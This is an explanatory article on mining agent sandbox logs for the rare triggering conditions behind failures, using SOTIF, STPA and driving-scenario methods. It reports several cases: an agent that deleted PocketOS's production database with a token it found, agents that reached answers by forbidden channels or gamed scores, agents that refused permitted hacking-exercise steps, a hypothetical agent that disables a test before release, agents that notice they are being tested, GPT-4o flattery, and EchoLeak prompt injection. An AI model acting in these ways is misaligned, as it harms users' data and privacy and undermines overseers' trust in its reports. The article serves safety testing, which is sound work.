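# Mining Simulation Logs for the Rare Conditions That Make AI Agents Fail

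## Agents, sandboxes, logs and the driving-safety idea of unknown hazards

In AI agent testing, log mining means searching the records of many runs for patterns that nobody specified in advance. One purpose is to find the rare circumstances in which an agent that normally behaves well does damage. The method has a forerunner in the testing of automated cars. In the late 2010s, carmakers began to treat crashes caused by vehicles in perfect working order as a separate problem, and an international standard, ISO 21448, now sets out how to look for the situations that lead to them.

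An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses again, until it reaches its goal or runs out of steps.

### A failure that needs two circumstances

In late April 2026, an agent was doing routine work for PocketOS, a company that provides software to car-rental businesses. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and was working in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When it encountered a mismatched login credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, which follows the account of PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated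 to its task, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026). A single call then deleted the production database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

Neither circumstance is exotic. Credentials stop matching for dull reasons, and companies leave tokens in files where they do not belong. An agent that hits the mismatch with no token in reach cannot delete anything, and one with a token in reach but no mismatch has no reason to go looking for it. (heise online also blames missing safeguards at Railway, so a full list of causes would be longer than two.)

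PocketOS lost live data. Developers would rather find such a failure in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can act without affecting real systems. Suppose they had given the same agent 10,000 sandboxed tasks, with a credential mismatch in 1% of them and, independently, a usable token in 1%. Both would occur in 0.01 × 0.01 of the tasks, or one task in total. The agent could finish the other 9,999 without incident, and its average score would look excellent.

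That example is invented, but experiments on combined hazards suggest the same thing. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares 16 models in test worlds with no hazard, with one of four hazards, and with several together. Of the failures flagged in the combined worlds, 18.9% did not occur in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Some of these may be due to chance, since an agent that behaved well once under a single hazard might have failed on a second try. Combining hazards also did not make every outcome worse. Collateral damage occurred in 1.5% of runs without hazards and 20.0% of runs with combined hazards, but it was most frequent, at 25.2%, in runs where the only hazard was a boundary that the agent could wrongly write across.

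Sandboxes themselves can also fail. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the sandbox system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes an agent that ran grep, a common text-search command, starting from the top of the file system. The search read a special system file, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Such a broad search is harmless on most machines, and the bug had no effect until something read that file.

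### Runs, logs and judges

A run is one complete recorded attempt by an agent at a task. Anthropic calls the attempt a trial and its record a transcript, while other researchers use the terms rollout, trajectory or trace. The log is the stored record of runs. It contains the prompts, tool calls, tool responses and metadata such as timestamps, and the model's reasoning where the developer has access to it.

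The main alternative to mining logs is the hand-built evaluation, a test whose situations and pass criteria people chose in advance. Such a test covers only what its designers thought to check, and it can wrongly fail or wrongly pass an agent. Anthropic describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. DeepSeek's engineers found tasks that appeared to pass although the agent had obtained the answers through channels it was not supposed to use. They concluded that checks on the final output cannot reliably establish whether an agent solved a task as intended.

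Logs can settle some of these cases. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several other bodies, gives an example. The researchers ran agents ten times on each of 40 hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, 400 runs in total. Scores were lower than expected. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring runs, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, which someone who saw only the scores would have taken for a lack of skill.

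To find out how common this was, they searched the logs for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. For patterns whose wording varies, researchers use a judge, a language model that labels or scores runs. Dubois and colleagues report that judges give promising results for explicit signs of misbehaviour, such as an agent openly gaming its score, but less certain results for subtle signs.

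### Harm with nothing broken

Two road-vehicle safety standards are relevant here. The older, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It prescribes how to prevent or contain the effects of faults such as a burned-out component or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how well someone can still avert the harm (controllability). This approach assumes that the system is safe when it does what its designers intended.

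Cars that steer and brake by interpreting their surroundings undermine that assumption. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead, and brakes. Every part works, but the system does not tell signs from vehicles well enough, and something about this sign on this road exposed the weakness. The weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that activates it is a triggering condition. Drivers know the result as phantom braking, which IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* lists among the failures that nobody had anticipated.

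Engineers saw the need for a second standard while revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). A provisional version appeared in January 2019. The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), extended the scope to every level of driving automation, and ISO has marked it for revision. Safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

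The border between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be regarded as a systematic fault, meaning a mistake built into every copy of a product, but treats them separately because the remedies differ. A low rating under one standard also doesn't rule out hazards under the other. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a component that needs only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262 can still contribute to a SOTIF hazard.

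By analogy, the two agent accidents described above fall on different sides of this border. DeepSeek's kernel contained a bug, which is an ordinary fault. At PocketOS, the token was valid and the deletion command worked as Railway had built it to, so the company lost its data without any part breaking. Controllability also applies to agents. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* warns that human drivers can help less as automation increases, and a nine-second deletion similarly leaves little time for anyone to step in.

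SOTIF covers misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee, but it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. If an agent obeyed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a web page, carmakers would treat the failure under a separate security standard. Researchers who test agents often ignore that division. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, for example, includes such injected instructions among its four hazards, alongside ordinary faults.

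### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios, which describe how a situation unfolds over time, by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. This gives four areas, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers as the standard does. Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 known hazardous scenarios, area 3 unknown hazardous scenarios, and area 4 unknown scenarios that are not hazardous.

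The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it from area 2 to area 1. Identification alone enlarges area 2, and safety doesn't improve until somebody changes the system or restricts its use.

Area 3 is the difficult one because engineers have no list of its scenarios to work through. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly. For unknown scenarios, they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough.

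The same researchers stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. If area 3 contains 1,000 scenarios that each occur once in 100 million runs, together they cause one failure in 100,000 runs. A single scenario in area 2 that occurs once in 1,000 runs is a hundred times as dangerous as all of them combined, if the harm is equal. When a developer reports fifty newly discovered failure situations, readers can therefore conclude little about safety until they know how often each occurs and how much harm it does.

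For agents, log mining is a candidate method for moving unsafe situations from area 3 to area 2. Searching the logs of many sandbox runs would have to reveal unknown unsafe situations that hand-built evaluations miss, and do so reliably enough to justify the cost of the runs.

### From the road to the sandbox

The parallel rests on three correspondences.

| Role in testing | Driving | Agents |
|---|---|---|
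| System under test | Vehicle with its driving software | Agent with its model and tools |
| Surroundings | Road situation: traffic, weather, signs | Task environment: files, permissions, messages, tool responses |
| Record | Drive recording | Log |

The last row is the loosest match. Reichenbächer and colleagues, of Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, argue that only data from customers' cars can show how often scenarios and triggering conditions occur together in traffic. A sandbox log contains only the tasks that somebody put into the sandbox, so while it can show that a mismatch plus a stray token is dangerous, it can't show how often real companies have both.

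Agents also differ from cars in what they act on. A car steers, accelerates and brakes among physical objects, while an agent reads text and issues commands, so a few words can be a condition that matters. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, revealed to the model that it was in a test by exposing a file path containing the word "benchmark". Test tracks for cars have no close equivalent. IEEE Spectrum likens the way a language model's reply changes with the order of the words in a prompt to the way a car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun.

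In both of those examples the input changed slightly, but an agent's output can vary even when its input stays the same, because developers usually have the model pick each next word at random from a set of likely ones. Anthropic runs several trials of each task for this reason. A circumstance can therefore make failure more likely without making it certain. If the agent in the invented example deleted the database in only one out of five runs with both a mismatch and a token, the one task in 10,000 with both would end without harm four times out of five, and the log would then contain no failure.

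Models also change quickly, and each new release can alter behaviour throughout the system. A scenario that developers had placed in area 1 may then no longer belong there. Analysis tools go out of date too. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals by keyword, the wording differed especially between model generations. Carmakers have a milder version of the problem. ISO 21448 requires them to plan for field monitoring before release, and to reconsider the risk when new hazards appear or old assumptions fail.

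### How far SOTIF has reached language models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published SOTIF analysis of a language-model agent that acts through software. The nearest work uses parts of SOTIF. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for power grids, vehicles, supercomputing and communication networks, and names SOTIF among the frameworks behind its five dimensions of trustworthiness. It uses SOTIF to argue that good task performance is not enough, since an agent must also respect hard limits when its goals conflict or its information is incomplete. The survey applies this as a principle but does not sort an agent's scenarios into SOTIF's four areas.

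In *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, a set of slides, Ramesh (2025), a research engineer at General Motors who speaks only for himself, notes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both pre-date generative AI. He leaves open how much of either would apply to language models, but mentions that the next version of ISO/PAS 8800, a newer standard on AI in road vehicles, may cover them. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) uses ISO/PAS 8800, but it is about language models inside cars. It finds that the standard contains little on value alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and human values and intentions.

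Agents can also do the testing instead of being tested. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), language-model agents write simulator scenario files to expose weaknesses in another autonomous system. The paper uses SOTIF vocabulary throughout.

Another idea from driving safety, the operational design domain, has spread further beyond driving. It is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as highways in dry weather. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending it to AI in general, arguing that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without saying what it is for. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the concept to language-model agents and covers what an agent is permitted to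 do as well as what it is physically able to do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital forbids it.

Khlaaf's point applies to the four areas, which Patel and colleagues describe as a division of the scenarios within a system's operational design domain. An agent with a command line and general instructions has no such domain unless someone defines one, and until then area 3 has no limit. A developer who wants to shrink area 3 must first list the tools, data and permissions the agent is supposed to have. At PocketOS, writing that list would have required deciding whether it included a token in an unrelated file.

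## What counts as a triggering condition

In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance within a scenario that activates a functional insufficiency and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. The insufficiency can be in the specification, if the designers asked for the wrong behaviour or overlooked a case, or in performance, if the system does not do what they asked well enough.

### From weakness to harm

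*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a driving example. A car uses radar to keep its distance from traffic, but the radar's field of view is too narrow for bends. This has no effect on a straight road, but on a bend the radar may miss a slower car ahead.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical calendar agent that resolves scheduling clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. The user enters a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting to 3 p.m. and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Nobody attacked the agent and none of its tools broke. The paper does not use SOTIF's terms, but the example has the same structure as the radar example.

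| Stage | Car with a narrow radar | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Radar sees too little of the road in bends | Agent does not separate what the user may read from what colleagues may read |
| Triggering condition | Slower car ahead on a bend | Private appointment clashes with a work meeting |
| Hazardous behaviour | Car does not slow down | Agent puts the appointment into an email |
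| Hazardous event | Gap to the slower car closes | Email goes to colleagues |
| Harm | Collision injures someone | Colleagues learn of the treatment |

A hazardous event occurs when the behaviour takes place in circumstances where it can do harm. The same email would have been harmless if sent to the user's doctor. A hazardous event does not always lead to harm, for instance if the driver brakes in time.

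Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the standard never defines hazardous behaviour, although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on that term. They propose working backwards from harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. This includes omissions, so a calendar agent that moved the meeting and told nobody would also have behaved hazardously if missing a meeting counts as harm.

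Agent testers have to decide for themselves whether it does. Under the car standards, only injury and damage to people's health count, which would exclude the leaked appointment and PocketOS's lost data.

### Faults, root causes, symptoms and attacks

Like a functional insufficiency, a fault lies inside the system and may have no effect until some circumstance, the triggering condition, activates it, as with the bug in DeepSeek's kernel. In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles whose software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). All of them had the weakness, but it mattered only where a road was closed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars drove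 past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, again over closed freeway lanes and also because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

A fault outside the system can still be a triggering condition, since SOTIF covers the effects of external systems. If an order database crashes, the team that maintains it will record a fault, while the team testing a customer-service agent that relies on the database will record a triggering condition that the agent should have handled.

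A root cause explains why the weakness exists. For the calendar agent, it might be a missing rule about private information. A user who never books medical appointments during meetings avoids the triggering condition, but the root cause remains and may cause a different leak.

Symptoms appear during or after the failure. For example, an agent that has deleted the wrong storage volume may apologise or start looking for backups. A search that compares failed runs with successful ones would rank apologies highly, even though suppressing the apology would not prevent the deletion. Timing rules out many symptoms, because a triggering condition must be present before the hazardous behaviour begins.

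A deliberate attack can activate a weakness just as an accident can. Carmakers treat attacks separately, and agent testers have a statistical reason to do the same, because the past frequency of an attack is a poor guide to its future frequency. A developer can estimate how often credentials expire, but an attacker repeats whatever works. Doshi and colleagues note that a persistent attacker may need only one success and can adapt to specific defences.

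SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse, which can combine with triggering conditions. ISO gives the example of a highway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm requires an inattentive driver, a triggering condition that makes the car steer wrongly, and another that stops the camera from detecting the inattention. Agents that ask for approval before risky actions have a similar weakness, because users who receive too many requests stop reading them.

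### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way of sorting the causes of agent incidents that draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

- System factors stay the same across uses and predispose the agent to fail. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
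- Contextual factors belong to a particular use and precipitate the failure. They concern the definition of the task, the tools and the information available.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task: in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

One of their examples is a customer-support agent that looks up a user's order history before giving advice. The order system sometimes refuses requests because the agent has made too many, and the agent then gives generic advice. The refusal is a contextual factor. Failing to notice that the history was missing would be an error of observation.

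Contextual factors are the closest match to triggering conditions, while system factors cover root causes and many functional insufficiencies. The match is imperfect because Ezell and colleagues also count attackers' hidden instructions as contextual factors. They acknowledge that system and contextual factors can be hard to separate. Some incidents also have no distinctive context. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly, and searching conversations for a special circumstance would not have revealed that cause.

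The framework also shows how much evidence a diagnosis needs. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information does not show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the full activity logs and the model's reasoning, although written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Developers who run their own sandboxes can keep these records from the start.

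### When identical runs end differently

ISO's definition suits a system that reacts in much the same way each time, so it needs probabilities to cover agents, whose reactions vary. Let F mean that a run ends in failure and C that some condition is present. C is a candidate triggering condition if P(F|C), the failure rate in runs with C, is well above P(F|not C), the rate in runs without it. C is only a candidate because it may accompany the real cause rather than be the cause, and it takes an experiment to establish which.

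The overall failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often C occurs:

P(F) = P(C) × P(F|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(F|not C)

Rearranging gives:

P(F) = P(F|not C) + P(C) × (P(F|C) − P(F|not C))

The last term, C's contribution, is how often C occurs multiplied by how much it raises the failure rate. Very different conditions can contribute the same amount, as these figures for 100,000 runs show.

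| | Rare condition | Common condition |
|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | 1 run in 10,000 | 1 run in 10 |
| Runs with the condition | 10 | 10,000 |
| Added chance of failure | 50% | 0.05% |
| Added failures | 5 | 5 |

Only the rare condition looks like a trigger. Suppose the agent fails in 0.1% of runs for other reasons. The rare condition raises that rate to about 50%, so it causes nearly every failure in its ten runs. The common condition raises the rate only to 0.15%. About 15 of its 10,000 runs fail, but ten of those would have failed anyway, and it would be hard to tell from the logs which ones.

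"Well above" has no fixed threshold, and passing one would not make a condition more urgent. Removing either the rare condition or the common one prevents five failures, but the remedies are likely to differ. A developer can have the agent stop and ask for help when it meets the rare condition. Doing the same for the common one, which occurs in a tenth of all runs, would make the agent much less useful.

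Putze and colleagues break down risk on the road in a similar way. For each known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event, they multiply four probabilities: that the condition occurs, that the behaviour follows, that the behaviour meets circumstances in which it can do harm, and that harm results. Suppose an agent meets a condition in 1 run in 10,000 and then deletes a storage volume half the time. If half of the deleted volumes hold live data, and one in five of those has no usable backup, the chance of permanent data loss in any run is 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 in 200,000. Sandbox runs can measure how often deletion follows the condition, but the other three figures depend on where the agent works.

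Adding up the results for all combinations gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, since combinations can overlap. The calculation assumes that harm arises only from combinations engineers have identified, which is a strong assumption for an agent. The formula with C does not need this assumption, because P(F|not C) includes failures that nobody has explained.

### Hard cases

Some failures may come from sampling chance alone. For example, an agent might delete the wrong file once, then complete the same task correctly every time. Random sampling happens inside the model and is not a condition of the scenario, so such a failure has no triggering condition. But a failure that looks random may also have a condition that nobody has noticed, and repeating the task helps to distinguish these cases. If the agent fails in 1 run in 10,000 on any task, 100 repetitions have only about a 1%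 chance of producing another failure. If something in this task makes it fail 30% of the time, 100 repetitions should produce about 30 failures.

A condition can also result from the agent's own earlier action. Suppose an agent switches off a failing test at step 3 and, at step 20, releases the software because it sees no failures. The disabled test is a triggering condition for the release, even though the agent created it. Driving engineers accept such cases. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists the vehicle's own behaviour as one of five groups of triggering conditions, alongside the environment, infrastructure, communication problems and other road users. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that a continuously operating system may influence which situations it meets. For example, a car that uses highways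 more often will encounter more trucks.

For such conditions, P(C) depends partly on the agent, so a new model can change it even if the tasks stay the same. The loop can also extend beyond a single run. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent's work enters the company's codebase, which the agent then reads as context for later tasks. Over months, its systematic errors could become part of the tests meant to catch them. A log of any single run would show only an agent following the existing code.

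Conditions made of several harmless parts, as at PocketOS, are easy to underestimate. Carlucci and colleagues give vague prompts, incomplete monitoring and reviewers' excessive trust in automation as examples of unremarkable things that can combine into a serious problem. Suppose circumstance A is present in 1 run in 10 and an independent circumstance B in 1 run in 1,000. Both occur together in 1 run in 10,000, and the agent then fails half the time. If only A is recorded, it appears to raise the failure rate by 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.05 percentage points. Those are the figures for the common condition in the table above, so both columns can describe the same five failures, depending on whether B is recorded. A common condition with a weak effect is therefore worth splitting further.

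A condition can be split too finely. A description that includes every detail of a failed run, down to the timestamp, has a failure rate of 100%, but it fits only that run and can't be used to predict whether another will fail. A useful condition has to be general enough to recur.

The parts of a triggering condition may also be correlated. A company that neglects its credentials probably leaves more tokens unsecured, which would make the dangerous pair more common than the product of the two frequencies. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for a similar dependence between a scenario and the triggering conditions that occur in it.

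Finally, a condition may exist only because the run is a test. For example, a sandbox's fake payment service might return an error that no real service produces, and the agent might respond by paying twice. P(F|C) may be high, but Putze and colleagues define the occurrence of a triggering condition as the probability of encountering it in operation. That probability is zero here, so the condition adds nothing to real risk, although it may expose a weakness that a real error could also activate. An agent that recognises signs of a test may also behave better than it otherwise would, which would hide failures.

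### Expert analysis and discovery in data

Engineers can look for triggering conditions by reasoning about the design or by searching records of what happened. The simplest way to reason about the design is to work through a catalogue of possible conditions. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues did this for the emergency brake of a test robot that detects obstacles with laser scanners. They started with a dry road in clear weather, added conditions from a catalogue, and discussed the effect of each with specialists. Heavy snow could shorten the scanners' range, dense fog could look like an obstacle, and heavy rain could lengthen the stopping distance. In this first round they added only one condition at a time, which makes causes easier to identify but can't reveal dangerous combinations.

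System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a more systematic method, treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every component works. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls what, and consider how each control action could be unsafe if it were missing, wrong, too early or late, or too long or short. For each unsafe action, they write loss scenarios explaining how it could happen.

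*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to a driverless car and adds a step for triggering conditions. The researchers examined one hazard, getting too close to a pedestrian, and two behaviours that could cause it: failing to stop and leaving the lane. They found 14 unsafe control actions and set aside two because they involved human remote operators. The other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. The researchers removed the scenarios caused by ordinary faults and linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions, such as a low sun that dazzles the sensors. Some conditions were relevant to more than 40 scenarios.

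That is a large yield from one hazard, but it depends on the starting list of hazards, which STPA does not supply. Graubohm and colleagues warn that if analysts forget a hazardous behaviour, everything that would have followed from it will be missing too. They reject the criticism that the method is little better than random brainstorming, but leave open how to check that an analysis is thorough and whether the method scales.

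Researchers have also applied STPA to AI systems, including agents. Doshi and colleagues adapted it to their calendar agent by asking what each affected person values and how the agent could harm it. They turned the answers into rules. One rule was that an email must not include details private to anyone other than its recipient. The rules were tested in a formal model of the agent, not in a running agent. An automated checker quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but found none once they were added.

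Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe control action was shutting the agent down too late because of a late warning or a slow decision procedure. They say other analysts would plausibly find different hazards, and decline to rank theirs because they have no data on how often each occurs. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool that uses a language model, and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls.

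Records can supply the missing frequencies and reveal conditions that no expert listed. Reichenbächer and colleagues are developing a method to estimate how often driving scenarios occur, using data from customers' cars, and researchers at Bosch have searched lidar data for conditions associated with failures. Unlike expert analysis, records are limited to what has already happened.

STPA and log mining could each have identified a different part of the problem behind the PocketOS deletion. An analyst using STPA would have listed "delete a volume" among the agent's control actions, seen that it was unsafe for a volume holding live data, and perhaps required human approval. The analyst could have done this without thinking of a mismatched credential in a staging environment. Log mining could have found the mismatch, but only if someone had run the agent in sandboxes where credentials sometimes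 failed and the agent could access a working token.

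## Describing situations so that runs can be compared

To compare failure rates with and without a condition, someone has to decide for every run whether the condition was present. This is rarely clear from the log alone. An expired credential may appear as an error code in one log, as a sentence in a chat message in another, and not at all in a third because the agent never tried to log in. Engineers working on driving had a similar problem with traffic recordings, and they solved much of it by agreeing on how to describe a situation.

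### Scenes, scenarios and levels of detail

A scene is a snapshot of the road, the objects on it and the state of everyone taking part. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) adopts the widely used definition of a scenario as at least two scenes in sequence, together with the actions, events and goals that connect them.

Experts who discuss hazards want plain language, but a simulator needs numbers. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, therefore proposed three levels of detail:

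- A functional scenario describes the situation in words. In their example, a car follows a truck through a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway.
- A logical scenario turns the words into variables and gives each one a range. The curve becomes a radius, the lanes get a width, and each vehicle gets a position along the road. Engineers can add probabilities and conditions. "Follows", for instance, means that the truck must be further along the road than the car.
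- A concrete scenario has one fixed value for every variable, so a simulator can run it.

Adding pass/fail criteria turns a scenario into a test case, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). Keeping the criteria separate from the scenario helps with log mining, because researchers can then search the same runs first for leaked data and later for deleted files.

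In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2018 definition of a concrete scenario is ambiguous. It could mean either the starting conditions alone or the full course of events. They reserve the term for the full course of events and call the starting conditions an attribute-level concrete scenario. The starting conditions determine what follows if every participant behaves predictably, but 100 runs of an agent from the same starting conditions can produce 100 different logs. Agent testers therefore need to record the starting conditions to know which runs are repetitions of each other, and the course of events to know what the agent encountered in each.

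### A storage clean-up as an example

The three levels were designed for traffic, but they also fit agent tasks. In an invented functional scenario, a user asks a coding agent to free up space in a cloud storage bucket (a container for files), and some old-looking files are still in use. The table gives a logical version of this scenario and one of many possible concrete versions.

| Variable | Range in the logical scenario | Value in one concrete scenario |
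|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Delete in this bucket, or in every bucket | Every bucket |
| Tool errors | 0 to 5 failed calls | 1 (looking up when files were last used) |
| Conflicting instructions | None, or a note in the bucket that contradicts the user | A note to keep everything from 2023 |
| Time pressure | No deadline, or 10 to 60 minutes | No deadline |
| Remaining budget | 5 to 200 steps | 40 steps |
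| State of the files | 100 to 10,000 files, 0% to 10% in use | 2,000 files, 1% in use |

Variables like these are worth recording for most agent tasks. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for signals such as permission errors, missing tools and unclear instructions. They also separate features of the environment from features of the agent's behaviour, such as repeatedly calling the same broken tool.

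The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a tester picks two settings each for permissions, instructions and deadlines, and three each for tool errors, budget and files. That makes 216 concrete scenarios, or 2,160 runs if the agent attempts each one ten times. A seventh variable with three settings would triple the total. Menzel and colleagues mention methods for choosing representative values, such as testing at the edges of a range, but add that these methods do not show how much testing is enough.

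Some variables also change during a run. The budget shrinks with every step, and a tool can fail partway through. It therefore helps to treat each step as a scene and to store the values from just before each risky action. If the agent deletes files at step 9 and the lookup fails at step 12, a table with one row per run will show both the deletion and the tool error, but not that the error came too late to cause the deletion.

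### Setting the boundaries

The ranges in a logical scenario depend on the operational design domain, the conditions a system is built for. The domain also determines which variables are needed. Menzel and colleagues note that scenarios for a highway pilot need terms for road geometry, traffic and weather, while scenarios for a system that parks cars in a garage need terms for the building's layout and may not need weather.

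A developer could define the clean-up agent's domain as situations where the user has named the buckets, deleted files can be recovered from version history, and the agent's credentials work only on those buckets. The concrete scenario in the table would then fall outside the domain, because the agent can delete files in every bucket. If the agent does damage in that scenario, the developer can train it to handle broad permissions or remove those permissions.

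An agent can also leave its domain partway through a run, for example by finding a token that gives it access to more systems. A log that contains only the starting permissions would not show this.

### Extracting scenarios from recordings

Scenario-based testing became a standard method with PEGASUS, a research project funded by the German economics ministry. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, credit the project with formalising the approach in 2019. In the usual workflow they describe, engineers collect traffic rules, expert knowledge, accident records and recordings of ordinary driving, turn them into a scenario database, and derive concrete test scenarios from it.

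PEGASUS was one of the projects that promoted OpenSCENARIO, a machine-readable language for scenarios, before the standards body ASAM took it over. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains that when engineers find a concrete scenario in a recorded drive, they assign it to a logical scenario whose ranges it fits or create a new logical scenario.

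A recording has no marks showing where one scenario ends and the next begins. In *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) start a new scenario whenever the observed car changes its behaviour, for instance by braking or changing lanes. A vehicle that overtakes without affecting the observed car does not start one. They wrote rules to detect these changes in highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, and compared the results with 119 changes they had labelled by hand. The rules found 109 of them and raised 38 false alarms. A neural network trained without labels to group snippets of driving found 86 and raised 199 false alarms.

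The researchers then sorted 16,768 lane-change scenarios into 64 clusters of similar scenarios. Each scenario consisted of the positions, speeds and accelerations of up to nine vehicles, which a neural network compressed into a short code. To test whether the clusters reflected what mattered, the researchers took a few dozen scenarios and added a distant car that had no influence on the observed car. Only 6.8% of the altered scenarios stayed in the same cluster as the original.

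They repeated the test after also training the network to predict what the observed car was doing and how strongly each neighbour affected it. The share of scenarios that stayed in the same cluster rose to 56.8%. This expert knowledge helped a great deal, but an irrelevant car still moved more than two in five scenarios to a different cluster.

Mütsch, Zipfl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs*, object to hand-picked features and let a network learn which features matter. They applied this method to 25,000 city driving scenarios. Requiring at least 25 scenarios per cluster produced 74 clusters but left 71.4% of the scenarios unclustered. The researchers interpret these as ordinary driving with no distinctive features. Lowering the minimum to five reduced the unclustered share to 36.9% but produced 1,724 clusters,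 too many to interpret. This trade-off is a problem for finding rare conditions, because a kind of situation that occurs 20 times cannot form its own cluster if the minimum is 25.

### Turning agent logs into a database

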